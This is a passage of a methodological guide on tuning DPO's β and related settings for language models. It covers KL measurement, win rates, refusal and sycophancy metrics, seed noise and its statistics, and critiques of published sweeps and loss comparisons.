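The result has sampling error, which few papers report. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 nats, the standard error is 0.33 nats when all 2,048 answers are independent, and up to 0.94 nats when the 8 answers to each prompt are nearly alike. For the same compute, using more prompts with fewer answers each would usually reduce this error.

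An estimate of KL divergence can be negative even though the true divergence can't. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 run at β = 0.1, the estimate was −0.0033 nats per token after one epoch and 0.008 at the end. The tenfold gap mentioned above was calculated by dividing by that small final value, so it may be safer to read it as "several times". A less noisy method computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position of the sampled answers and adds these up. This sum has the same expected value as the noisier estimate and is never negative.

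Per-token figures also need a definition, because they can be averaged in more than one way. If one answer has 100 tokens and a difference of 50 nats, and another has 400 tokens and a difference of 40 nats, averaging the two per-token values gives 0.30, while dividing the total difference by the total number of tokens gives 0.18. The per-answer figure also grows if a setting makes the model write longer answers, so it is best to report both per-answer and per-token figures, along with the average length. Writing out the KL formula avoids confusion, since Kruzhilov calls KL(π‖π_ref) the forward KL, while Rafailov and colleagues use that name for KL(π_ref‖π).

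KL measures how far a policy has moved, and two policies can move equally far in different directions. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained a 0.5B model on preference data with a known bias. Ordinary DPO reached a KL of 0.037 and scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two measures of the bias. A version designed to remove the bias reached a similar KL (0.025) but scored 0.55 and 0.62. A DPO run that trained an adapter at a higher learning rate had a lower KL (0.032) than the ordinary run but even more bias.

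### Outcomes worth recording

The main score reported for chat models is usually the length-controlled win rate, and average answer length should be reported with it. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback pair, adjusting for length reduced the win-rate gap from 20 points to 14, so length accounted for about a third of the apparent difference.

Using several chat benchmarks is better than using one, though they tend to agree. Mahadik and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.84 between pairs of chat benchmarks, depending on model size. For pairs of fixed benchmarks, the average was −0.10 to 0.27. The fixed benchmarks correlate less because they test different abilities, and the setting that is best for one is often not the best for another.

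Scores on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or explicit formatting instructions, don't depend on a judge's taste. They can also conflict sharply with chat scores. For Qwen3-8B at β = 0.01, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat benchmarks and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the benchmarks with checkable answers. Each task should have its own column in the results, because an average can hide a collapse on one task. Among the 16 settings for customer-service agents, one reduced the banking score to 0.01.

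Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts existing text, is a poor substitute for these outcomes. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) used it to compare three values of β for writing nursing notes and preferred β = 0.05. The perplexities were 14.20, 13.98 and 14.12, each with a spread of about 2.9. The significance tests compared each value with the model before DPO, so they don't show that any β was better than another. Low perplexity also doesn't show that a note is accurate.

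#### Refusals and harmful compliance

A win rate can improve while safety gets much worse. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Three rows from their results show how much these measures can diverge.

| Preference data | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 44.2 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
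| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| UltraFeedback, rated by aspect | 52.8 | 69.3 | 91.9 |

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. They varied the data and not β, but if the labels favour unsafe answers, settings that let the policy move further from the reference model will probably reduce safety more. Those settings may also score best on chat benchmarks. With UltraFeedback, the choice of β might matter much less for safety.

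The choice of prompts also affects what a sweep detects. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured how much models' refusals fell during DPO on Chatbot Arena preferences, averaging over three seeds. For a model whose pretraining had ended on web text, refusals fell by 1.6 points on AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful requests, and by 15.5 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmless ones. A sweep that tracked only AdvBench would have missed most of the drop.

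Harmful and harmless requests need separate refusal rates, because a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe when tested only on harmful requests. *DOG-DPO* (2026) therefore adds a check on 250 safe XSTest prompts, and *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots both rates side by side for each model.

Measured rates depend on the counting rule and the judge. Across the models in *RefusalBench* (2026), the refusal rate on biology research prompts was 30.2% when only clear refusals counted and 47.3% when partial answers counted too. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), three judge models agreed on whether a response was a refusal at least 97.7% of the time. They agreed less about harm, and replacing one judge with another moved the overall rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. Changing the judge halfway through a sweep could easily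 outweigh the effect of β.

#### Truthfulness, sycophancy and opinions

TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is easy to add to a sweep. Mahadik and colleagues included it among their fixed benchmarks but did not measure refusals or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A simple test for sycophancy is to ask each factual question twice, once plainly and once with the user stating a wrong answer, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. Raters often like agreement, so sycophancy may raise a judged win rate.

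Win rates also don't measure shifts in opinion. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built training sets from survey questions on which two demographic groups disagree. They varied the share of answers that matched one group's majority from 0% to 100%. On questions that the training data covered, DPO made the models more one-sided than the data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this amplification. The training data compared opinions directly, which is less common in ordinary preference data. It would be useful to know whether a larger β also reduces the amplification.

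### Scores against KL and the Pareto front

The easiest way to compare settings at the same KL is to plot score against KL, with one curve for each β. Where one curve lies above the others, β changed more than how far the policy moved. If a curve is still rising at the highest KL, settings that move the policy further may be worth trying. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, a DPO variant that trains on fresh answers had its highest quality rating at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested. The KL values in the paper's plot were smoothed, so the plot shows the overall trend more reliably than the KL of any single checkpoint.

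When two outcomes conflict, a Pareto front shows which settings are worth considering. A setting is on the front if no other is at least as good on both outcomes and better on one. The results in the next table are invented.

| Setting | KL per answer (nats) | Win rate (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 20 | 95 | 60 |
| A | 8 | 26 | 95 | 61 |
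| B | 15 | 32 | 94 | 61 |
| C | 24 | 33 | 93 | 59 |
| D | 40 | 34 | 84 | 55 |
| E | 45 | 30 | 86 | 52 |

For win rate and refusals, the front consists of A, B, C and D. Setting E is not on it because B and C beat it on both measures, and the reference is not on it because A has the same refusal rate and a higher win rate. The front doesn't determine which setting is best, but it does show the trade-off at each step. Going from C to D raises the win rate by one point but worsens the refusal rate by nine points. Noise can put a setting on the front, so a one-point advantage should carry little weight in the choice.

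### Rules for picking a setting

**It is safer to fix the selection rule before looking at the scores.** *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a comparison of reinforcement learning methods in which one method led on validation accuracy at step 40 and another on the highest reward within 100 steps. Someone free to choose the metric afterwards could have declared either method the winner. The weights in an average can also change which setting is selected. In the Mahadik sweep, seven of the eleven benchmarks were fixed, and giving the chat and fixed groups equal weight changed the selected learning rate for two of the five models.

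For the invented table, a developer could choose the setting with the highest win rate among those that lose no more than 2 points on either refusals or mathematics. If other eligible settings are within one standard error of that win rate, the developer would choose whichever setting in that range has the lowest KL. The limits rule out D and E, which leaves C with the highest win rate. The standard error on 805 prompts is about 1.7 points, so B is within range of C, and the developer would choose B for its lower KL. A real rule would also limit refusals of harmless requests. The limits also have to be tested on enough prompts, because with 500 harmful requests and a refusal rate of 94%, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and a 2-point limit would sometimes reject a good setting by chance.

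**Selection and the final score should use separate prompts.** If 16 settings were equally good and each score had independent noise of 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 2.6 points too high on average. Rescoring the chosen setting on new prompts removes the part of that bias that comes from the choice of prompts. A developer who plans to report AlpacaEval 2 should therefore tune on a different prompt set.

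**It is better to evaluate with a different judge from the one that labelled the data.** GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and AlpacaEval 2 normally uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, so a model trained on one and tested on the other can score higher by learning the judge's quirks. Adding a second judge is an easy way to check for this. When Mahadik and colleagues compared the rankings from a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge, the correlation was at least 0.90 for models of 1.7B and larger, but −0.27 for the 0.6B model, whose answers may have been too similar to tell apart. Two judges can agree because they share a bias, such as favouring long or agreeable answers, so some human ratings are still useful before an important release.

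**A setting in a flat region is a better choice than one at a sharp peak.** An isolated high score is more likely to be luck, and a setting whose neighbouring values also score well should still work after small changes in the data or the code. *DiffCoT* (2026), which trains models on mathematical reasoning with a DPO loss, reports four sets of accuracies across β. In all four, β = 0.1 was best and 0.15 was within half a point, while 0.05 and 0.2 lost between 0.8 and 3.0 points. A β between 0.1 and 0.15 would be a safe choice there.

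On a grid, a developer can average each score with those of its four neighbours. In the previous section's invented grid of β and learning rate, the 28% setting averages 22.8% and the 25% setting averages 21.4%, so the 28% setting is still the choice. Because β and the learning rate partly offset each other, good settings often lie along a diagonal, and this average can underrate them. Repeating the run is a better way to check a suspiciously high score.

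**Settings are best chosen on the model and data that will be used.** Mahadik and colleagues repeated a nine-setting grid with UltraFeedback in place of their main dataset. For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting on the main dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. For the 0.6B model, the same setting was best on both, so trials on a small model would not have revealed this reversal.

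Short runs on the target model were a better guide. On all eleven benchmarks, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. This is more encouraging than the summarisation sweep in which low-β runs peaked early and then declined, and it supports using early scores to drop the weakest half of a grid. Choosing among the rest still takes complete runs. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each setting with only one seed, so some of their best settings may have ranked highly by chance.

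## How many seeds to run and what few seeds can show

Many published β sweeps train one model per setting. If one setting scores two points above its neighbour, the gap could come from β or from random variation, and a second pair of runs might reverse it. The number of runs a developer needs depends on the size and source of that variation.

### Where the noise comes from

A score can change for four reasons while every coefficient stays the same.

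| Source | How to measure it alone | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Resample the prompts for one fixed model | Use more prompts, and the same ones for every setting |
| Generated answers | Generate again from the same checkpoint | Average several answers per prompt, or always take the likeliest token |
| Judge | Repeat the judgments on the same answers | Average repeated judgments, with the answers in both orders |
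| Training | Retrain with a new seed | Train more runs |

Averaging removes only random variation. If a judge likes long answers, it will like them just as much on the tenth repeat.

Prompt noise is the easiest to calculate. For a win rate p on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Khorasani and colleagues used 224 prompts for their HelpSteer2 comparison, which gives ±6.5 points at a 50% win rate. Their length-averaged method won 64.7% of comparisons with DPO and SimPO won 63.0%, a gap of 4 prompts. Both methods were compared with the same DPO answers, so some of the noise cancels. But even if their outcomes differed on only those 4 prompts, a sign test would give p = 0.125. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim a significant difference.

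In the same paper, a near-copy of DPO scored about 7 points higher on one set of prompts than on another. Only the prompts differed, since both scores came from the same frozen model, with deterministic generation and a fixed reward model as judge. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts, so ±3.5 points with 805 prompts becomes ±1.7 with 3,220.

### How large training noise is

No formula gives the training noise in advance, so developers have to measure it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did so only after spending weeks interpreting differences between single runs. They were fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, using supervised training rather than DPO. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They estimated that this was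 about twice the noise from the choice of questions. The best and worst seeds differed by more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

The low-scoring run did not give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting errors explain part of its lower score. Other measurements varied little. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The run-to-run standard deviation, s, therefore needs a separate estimate for each score.

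Several papers give comparable figures for DPO. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, trained Llama 3 8B on different parts of UltraFeedback with three seeds each. (The paper labels these runs SimPO, but their averages match its DPO results.) Liu and colleagues, in their work on survey opinions, repeated DPO with three seeds at each of 11 data mixtures. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, used online DPO, which collects new labels on the policy's own answers during training. For comparison, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much older and smaller model, on 13 language tasks with five seeds each.

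| Study | Training | Score | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised | Reasoning accuracy | 4.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | DPO | AlpacaEval win rate | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | DPO | MT-Bench win rate | 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | DPO after supervised training | Agreement with one group's opinions | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Oh and colleagues | Online DPO | Harmlessness win rate | 0.3 to 38.7 |
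| Zhou and colleagues | Supervised | Accuracy and similar scores | 0.07 to 18.2 |

DPO isn't unusually noisy in these figures. In the opinion experiments, it had a smaller spread than supervised training on all three models tested. But when DPO followed reinforcement learning, the spread reached 7.6 points on one model.

#### Collapsed runs

The largest values in the table don't describe ordinary scatter. Oh and colleagues attribute their largest spreads to individual seeds collapsing. In one online DPO setup, the average win rate was 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, which is what two runs near 96% and one near 29% would produce. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a typical run there would score. When runs fall into two groups like this, listing every score is more useful than giving a mean and standard deviation.

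If none of three runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). After ten runs without a collapse, that limit falls to 26%.

Noise can also change sharply with the training settings. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with almost the same number of training examples. The standard deviation was 0.5 points in the version trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 18.2 points in the one trained at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate may not be the only cause, but a developer can't assume that s measured at a cautious setting also applies at an aggressive one.

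#### When more prompts reduce the spread between seeds

Part of s comes from the limited size of the test set, even when every run answers the same questions. Suppose two runs disagree on a share d of n yes-or-no questions, and each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard deviation of √(d/n), so the standard deviation of each run's accuracy is √(d/(2n)).

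On MRPC, a paraphrase task, Zhou and colleagues' runs disagreed on 7.8% of 408 questions. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 1.0 points, and they measured 0.9. On QQP, which has 40,430 test questions, it predicts 0.07 points, matching the measured value. On both tasks, the runs were about equally good but got different questions right, so a larger test set would shrink s without more training. On the noisy version of RTE, the formula predicts 1.7 points, less than a tenth of the measured spread. Some of those runs were much worse than others, so a larger test set wouldn't help.

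### Seed arithmetic

Suppose a developer trains n runs at each of two settings and the spread is similar at both. The 95% interval for the difference between their means extends

t·s·√(2/n)

either way, where t comes from Student's t distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. The last column shows how uncertain s itself is when it comes from the runs at one setting.

| Seeds per setting | 95% half-width for a difference | True spread relative to the estimate |
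|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3s | 0.4 to 32 times |
| 3 | 2.3s | 0.5 to 6 times |
| 5 | 1.5s | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.9s | 0.7 to 1.8 times |

Three seeds can show that noise is a problem, but they are too few to estimate its size precisely. For their three Greek runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos give an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation across seeds.

In the three-seed results from Lee and colleagues, training on the third of the data with consistently good answers gave an average AlpacaEval win rate of 16.8%, while training on a random third gave 13.2%. The pooled standard deviation is 0.7, which gives a half-width of 1.6 points, so three seeds are enough to tell these two apart. The full dataset scored 18.0%, but its 1.3-point lead over the selected third is within the half-width of 1.9, so it remains unclear which of those is better. On MT-Bench the selected third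 led the random third by 0.7 points, well within the half-width of nearly 5.

Pooling s across settings makes these estimates much more precise. Liu and colleagues ran three seeds at each of 11 mixtures, so their pooled estimate has 22 degrees of freedom, and the true value is probably between 0.8 and 1.4 times the estimate. In a small sweep with four finalists and four seeds each, pooling cuts the half-width for a difference from 1.7s to 1.5s. Pooling works only if the spread is similar at every setting, so collapsed runs have to be excluded.

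A significant result also needs some luck. If the true difference equals the half-width, the test will detect it only about half the time. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference D, each setting needs roughly

n = 21·(s/D)²

seeds. That is about 5 seeds for a difference of 2s (slightly more in practice, because s is only an estimate), 21 for a difference of s and 84 for half of s. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that their largest effect, 6.3 points, needed 11 seeds per recipe and a 3.2-point effect needed 40. They couldn't afford either. Most academic groups couldn't run 21 seeds at every β, so differences smaller than s are usually out of reach for this kind of experiment.

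### The best score in a sweep is too high

If 8 settings are equally good and each gets one run, the best score will exceed their true mean by about 1.4s on average, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. With 24 settings, the excess is about 1.9s. The gap between the best and worst scores will average 2.8s with 8 settings and 3.9s with 24, so even if a coefficient has no effect, a sweep over it can make some settings look better than others. Averaging three seeds per setting divides all these figures by 1.7.

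Whether the excess matters depends on what the developer does next. If a checkpoint benefited from luck in training, it is a better model, and a developer who releases it keeps that benefit and loses only the luck on the test prompts. A developer who reuses the winning β in a new run, or a reader who copies it from a paper, should expect to lose both kinds of luck.

Reporting a range of good settings is often more accurate than reporting a single best one. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, did this for a different choice, how to split an annotation budget between supervised training and DPO or reinforcement learning. They kept every split that scored within a set tolerance of the best. Most of their sweep used one seed, but they repeated the DPO experiments for mathematics and summarisation on Llama models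 with three seeds, and the broad trends held.

They chose a split by sweeping a small model and taking the middle of its good range. With a 5% tolerance, that choice was also within tolerance on the larger model in 94.3% of cases. For β, the equivalent would be the middle of the good range on a logarithmic scale. The best score is usually inflated, so a range measured down from it tends to be slightly too narrow.

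### Getting more from the same runs

#### Fitting a curve in log β

If the score changes smoothly with β, neighbouring runs contain information about each other, and a fitted curve can use it. The simplest choice is a parabola,

score = a + b·u + c·u²,

where u is log₁₀ β measured from the middle of the range. With seven values half a decade apart and one run each, the fitted score at the middle value has a standard error of 0.58s. Three separate runs at that β would give the same precision.

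The curve's peak, at u = −b/(2c), also gives an estimate of the best β. Suppose s is known to be 1 point, the true peak is at the middle value, and the score is 2 points lower when β is ten times larger or smaller. The seven runs locate the peak to within a factor of about 1.5 either way. Picking the β with the highest score would find the right value a little less than half the time.

These gains depend on the curve having roughly the right shape. A parabola can't fit a sudden drop, so it is better to leave out collapsed runs and fit only the values near the peak. The fit also can't rule out a sharp change, because a parabola is always smooth.

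#### Pairing seeds

Using the same seeds at every setting requires no extra compute. If a seed's data order or starting weights help at two values of β, the shared effect cancels when the two scores are subtracted. The standard deviation of a paired difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)), where s is the standard deviation of scores at each setting and ρ is the correlation between the two settings' scores, both taken across seeds.

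A paired analysis has fewer degrees of freedom, though, so with three seeds its interval is narrower than the unpaired one only if ρ is above about 0.6. The threshold falls to about 0.3 with five seeds and about 0.14 with ten. Pairing is more likely to help between neighbouring values of β than between distant ones. It should also help when the seed controls which examples go into training, as it did for Wang and colleagues, because a good sample of data is likely to be good at both settings. Researchers have to choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before they see the results, or they could pick whichever gives the more favourable answer.

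### A narrow band of good values: the Pollanen sweep

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) reports sudden changes in ability as β varies, and damage that remains after β is lowered again. Both findings would matter a lot to anyone running a sweep if they hold, but they are based on few runs and very few test questions.

Pollanen trained Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run trained an adapter for 200 steps, with 4 pairs per step and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The paper doesn't name the preference dataset. Fourteen short probes tested five abilities, with two to four probes for each. A probe's score is the log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means that the correct answer has the higher probability per token. The main sweep used one seed, with five at selected points.

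The paper makes three main claims:

- Mistral's average logic score is positive only in a narrow band near β = 0.01, which Pollanen describes as a phase transition.
- In Llama 2, the DPO margin and the logic score have a correlation of −0.91 across the sweep, so choosing β by its margin would favour models that are worse at logic.
- Training at a higher β first causes losses that remain after β returns to 0.01. Pollanen calls this hysteresis.

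#### The band

These are Mistral's logic scores around the proposed band.

| β | Logic score |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | −0.33 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 |

The scores from five seeds at β = 0.006 had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of 0.13. The three positive scores are therefore only 0.3 to 1.3 standard deviations above zero. Pollanen acknowledges that scores in and around the band can change sign with the seed.

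The six scores from β = 0.008 to 0.020 average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so seed noise alone could explain the sign changes among them. The other seven scores average −0.44. Mistral probably did better on these probes in the middle range of β, although the grouping was chosen after seeing the scores. The evidence that scores change sharply at the ends of that range is much weaker. The most suggestive step is the rise of 0.39 between β = 0.006 and 0.008, but with this much noise the 95% range for the difference between two single runs extends to 0.35, and the sweep contains 12 such steps.

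This sweep also shows the risk of fitting a parabola over too wide a range of β. A parabola fitted to all 13 scores peaks near β = 0.012, a reasonable location, but its height there is −0.09. The scores far from the peak flatten the curve and pull it below the scores in the middle.

More seeds wouldn't solve the larger problem that "logic" here means only three questions. At β = 0.01, their scores were −0.62, 2.38 and −1.62. If they were a random sample of logic questions, the standard error of their average would be 1.2, about 30 times the average itself. The sign of the average is therefore almost no evidence about Mistral's reasoning in general.

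The repeats at β = 0.01 show how misleading one run can be.

| Ability | Single run in the main sweep | Average of five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Format | −0.90 | −0.76 |
| Resistance to false claims | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The logic result became stronger with more seeds, which is evidence that the improvement near β = 0.01 is real. The score for resisting false claims, Pollanen's measure of sycophancy, changed from clearly positive to clearly negative.

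#### The correlation

A correlation of −0.91 across 13 settings is far too strong to be chance, but any two quantities that rise or fall steadily with β will correlate strongly across a sweep, whether or not one affects the other. If the margin includes the factor β, as logged margins often do, that factor causes part of the margin's change. The correlation also doesn't show that the change in logic was large. Pollanen describes Llama 2's logic as frozen, with negative scores throughout the reported runs.

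In Mistral the same correlation was +0.27 (95% interval about −0.3 to 0.7). The finding is a reason not to choose β by the margin it produces, and larger sweeps support this, but the finding doesn't establish a general conflict between preference learning and logic.

Pollanen also reports that Mistral's GSM8K accuracy peaked at β = 0.02 while its logic scores were "strongly negative". But the logic score at that β in the paper's table is −0.02, well within seed noise of zero.

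#### Lasting harm from a higher β

For the hysteresis claim, Pollanen compared two training paths with five seeds each. The first used β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and the second used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. Logic averaged 0.29 on the first path and −0.12 on the second (paired t-test, p = 0.032).

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.0625. That is the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs, since five differences all have the same sign by chance 2 times in 32. The test could not have reached 0.05, so its result neither weakens nor confirms the claim. The t-test is significant on its own, but Pollanen tested three abilities, and multiplying p by three to correct for this raises it to 0.096 for logic and 0.063 for format, both above 0.05.

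A more basic problem with the design is that the second path also trained for twice as long. Extra DPO steps can harm a model even at a constant β, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a higher β from that of more training. A third path, with 400 steps at β = 0.01, would have separated them and required five more short runs.

#### What still stands

Mistral was much more sensitive to the seed than Llama 2. At β = 0.006, its variance across seeds on the logic probes was 27 times as large. With five seeds for each model, the 95% interval for that ratio is wide, roughly 3 to 260, but excludes 1.

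Some of the smoother trends also look reliable. Mistral's score on negated questions fell from 5.12 at β = 0.002 to 3.66 at 0.01 and 2.02 at 0.1, with only small reversals in between. Runs at many values of β support that decline, although each value had only one run.

The best candidate for a sudden change is the drop in Mistral's format score from 4.44 at β = 0.0005 to −0.62 at β = 0.001, which gets less attention in the paper. The drop is about 40 times the seed standard deviation measured at β = 0.006. A few repeats at those two β values would show whether the drop is real or one of the runs was an outlier. Pollanen's advice to run at least three seeds near any peak and not to select on the margin alone is sound.

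### What one run per setting can support

A sweep with one seed can still answer some questions, especially if s is known from repeats at a few settings.

| Claim | Is one run per setting enough? | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Training can collapse at this β | Yes | Repeats, to estimate how often |
| One setting is much better than another | Yes, if the gap is well above 3s | A repeat of both settings |
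| The score rises or falls smoothly with β | Yes, with many values of β | A fitted curve with its uncertainty |
| This exact β is best | No | A curve fit, then new seeds for the finalists |
| Setting A ranks just above setting B | No | About 21·(s/D)² seeds for each |
| The score jumps between two neighbouring values | No | Five or more seeds on each side |
| β has no effect | Rarely | An interval that excludes any effect large enough to matter |

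The threshold is 3s because the difference between two single runs has a 95% range of ±2.8s from noise alone. It applies only to a comparison that the developer chose in advance, because the best and worst scores in a sweep of 24 equally good settings will usually differ by more than 3s.

With few seeds, it is easy to conclude wrongly that something has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing only the seed moved their scores by nearly 8 points. They still concluded that careful data selection "does nothing", because a selected subset scored 69.5% and a random one 69.0%, with one run each. If their standard deviation across seeds of 4.4 points applies here too, the 95% interval for that difference is about ±12 points, so selection could have helped or hurt a lot.

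A null result is more convincing when the seed standard deviation s is tiny. Feng and Yang's accuracy on the question-matching task QQP differed by only 0.06 points across three values of β. Zhou and colleagues measured a seed standard deviation of 0.07 points on the same task with different models. If the noise was similar, even single runs would rule out an effect of more than about 0.3 points between any two of those values, and few developers would care about a smaller one.

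## Comparing methods and reporting the sweep

A new loss can appear to beat DPO because its developers tried more settings for it or chose a better search range. The best score in a sweep rises with the number of settings tried, so if someone tries 3 settings of one loss and 24 of an equally good one, the second will usually score higher. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points, its lead will average about 3 points.

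Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, list the same numbers of settings for DPO and SimPO. Their method, RMiPO, adapts SimPO's margin to each pair and uses three fixed constants. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, its length-controlled win rate was 49.1%, compared with 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO.

The placement of the range can matter more than the number of runs. Liao and colleagues list values from 0.01 to 1 for IPO's coefficient, and IPO scored 11.8% on Mistral 7B, almost 10 points below SimPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both losses on the same base model, IPO scored 24.5% and SimPO 23.1%. Their best β for IPO was 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value in the other list. (This assumes that both codebases sum log-probabilities over tokens.)

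Baseline scores can also come from earlier papers. Liao and colleagues describe extensive tuning of every baseline, but their scores for DPO, IPO and SimPO on Mistral 7B match the 2024 SimPO paper to the decimal and were probably taken from it. Reusing scores saves compute, but the baselines are then only as well tuned as they were in 2024.

Equal numbers of runs don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because a loss with three coefficients needs a larger search than a loss with one. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the tuning budget can substantially change how algorithms rank on control tasks and Atari games. The fairest approach is probably to give each method the same total compute, including pilot runs, and to search the coefficients that matter for that method.

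### Eight losses on similar grids

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, with four pointwise losses, which have a separate term for each answer. APO-Zero and NCA, two of the pointwise losses, apply a sigmoid to each answer's βr. The table shows the best score for each loss. The summarisation scores are win rates over reference summaries, the chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the maths scores are averages over six benchmarks.

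| Loss | Type | Llama 3B, summaries | Llama 3B, chat | Llama 8B, chat | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
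| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Most of the gaps are small. On summaries, seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. On Llama 8B, the best pairwise loss leads DPO by only 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each score.

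On Llama 8B, the larger gap is between the two types, with every pairwise loss scoring at least 3.6 points above every pointwise one. The same ordering held on Mistral 7B, though SimPO's 23.1% was only slightly above Cal-DPO's 22.5%. The types also separated on Qwen 14B but overlapped on Qwen 7B.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses to how each treats the general level of scores for a prompt. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so the loss does not push the model to shift that level. A pointwise loss does reward such shifts, and learning them may use up capacity needed to rank harder pairs. In a toy experiment with very small networks and 1,000 seeds, the gap appeared only when prompts differed in their general score level and the network was of intermediate size.

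This explanation fits the gap being larger on Llama 8B than on 3B. But nobody measured in advance which tasks were easy, intermediate or hard for each model, so it could fit almost any pattern of gaps.

### What the checks rule out

The first check is whether the result depends on one lucky setting per loss. On Llama 8B, the three best settings for each loss averaged between 25.7% and 27.1% for the pairwise losses and between 20.3% and 22.8% for the pointwise ones. Even the lowest pairwise average is above the best single pointwise score, so one lucky setting can't explain the gap.

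Unequal search effort can't easily explain the gap either. The published grids for Llama 8B have 7 to 24 settings for each pairwise loss and 24 to 36 for each pointwise loss. The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. Three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest rate tried, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, so a higher one might have widened it.

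The second check is a permutation test, which calculates the difference between group averages for each of the 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one. On Llama 8B, p was 1/70, or 0.014, for all four chat measures.

The p-value is 1/70, the lowest possible, whenever every pairwise score is above every pointwise score, however small the gap. It is therefore the same for AlpacaEval 2, where the nearest scores of the two types were 3.6 points apart, and for MT-Bench, where they were 0.06 points apart on a ten-point scale. The four measures also come from the same eight trained models, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

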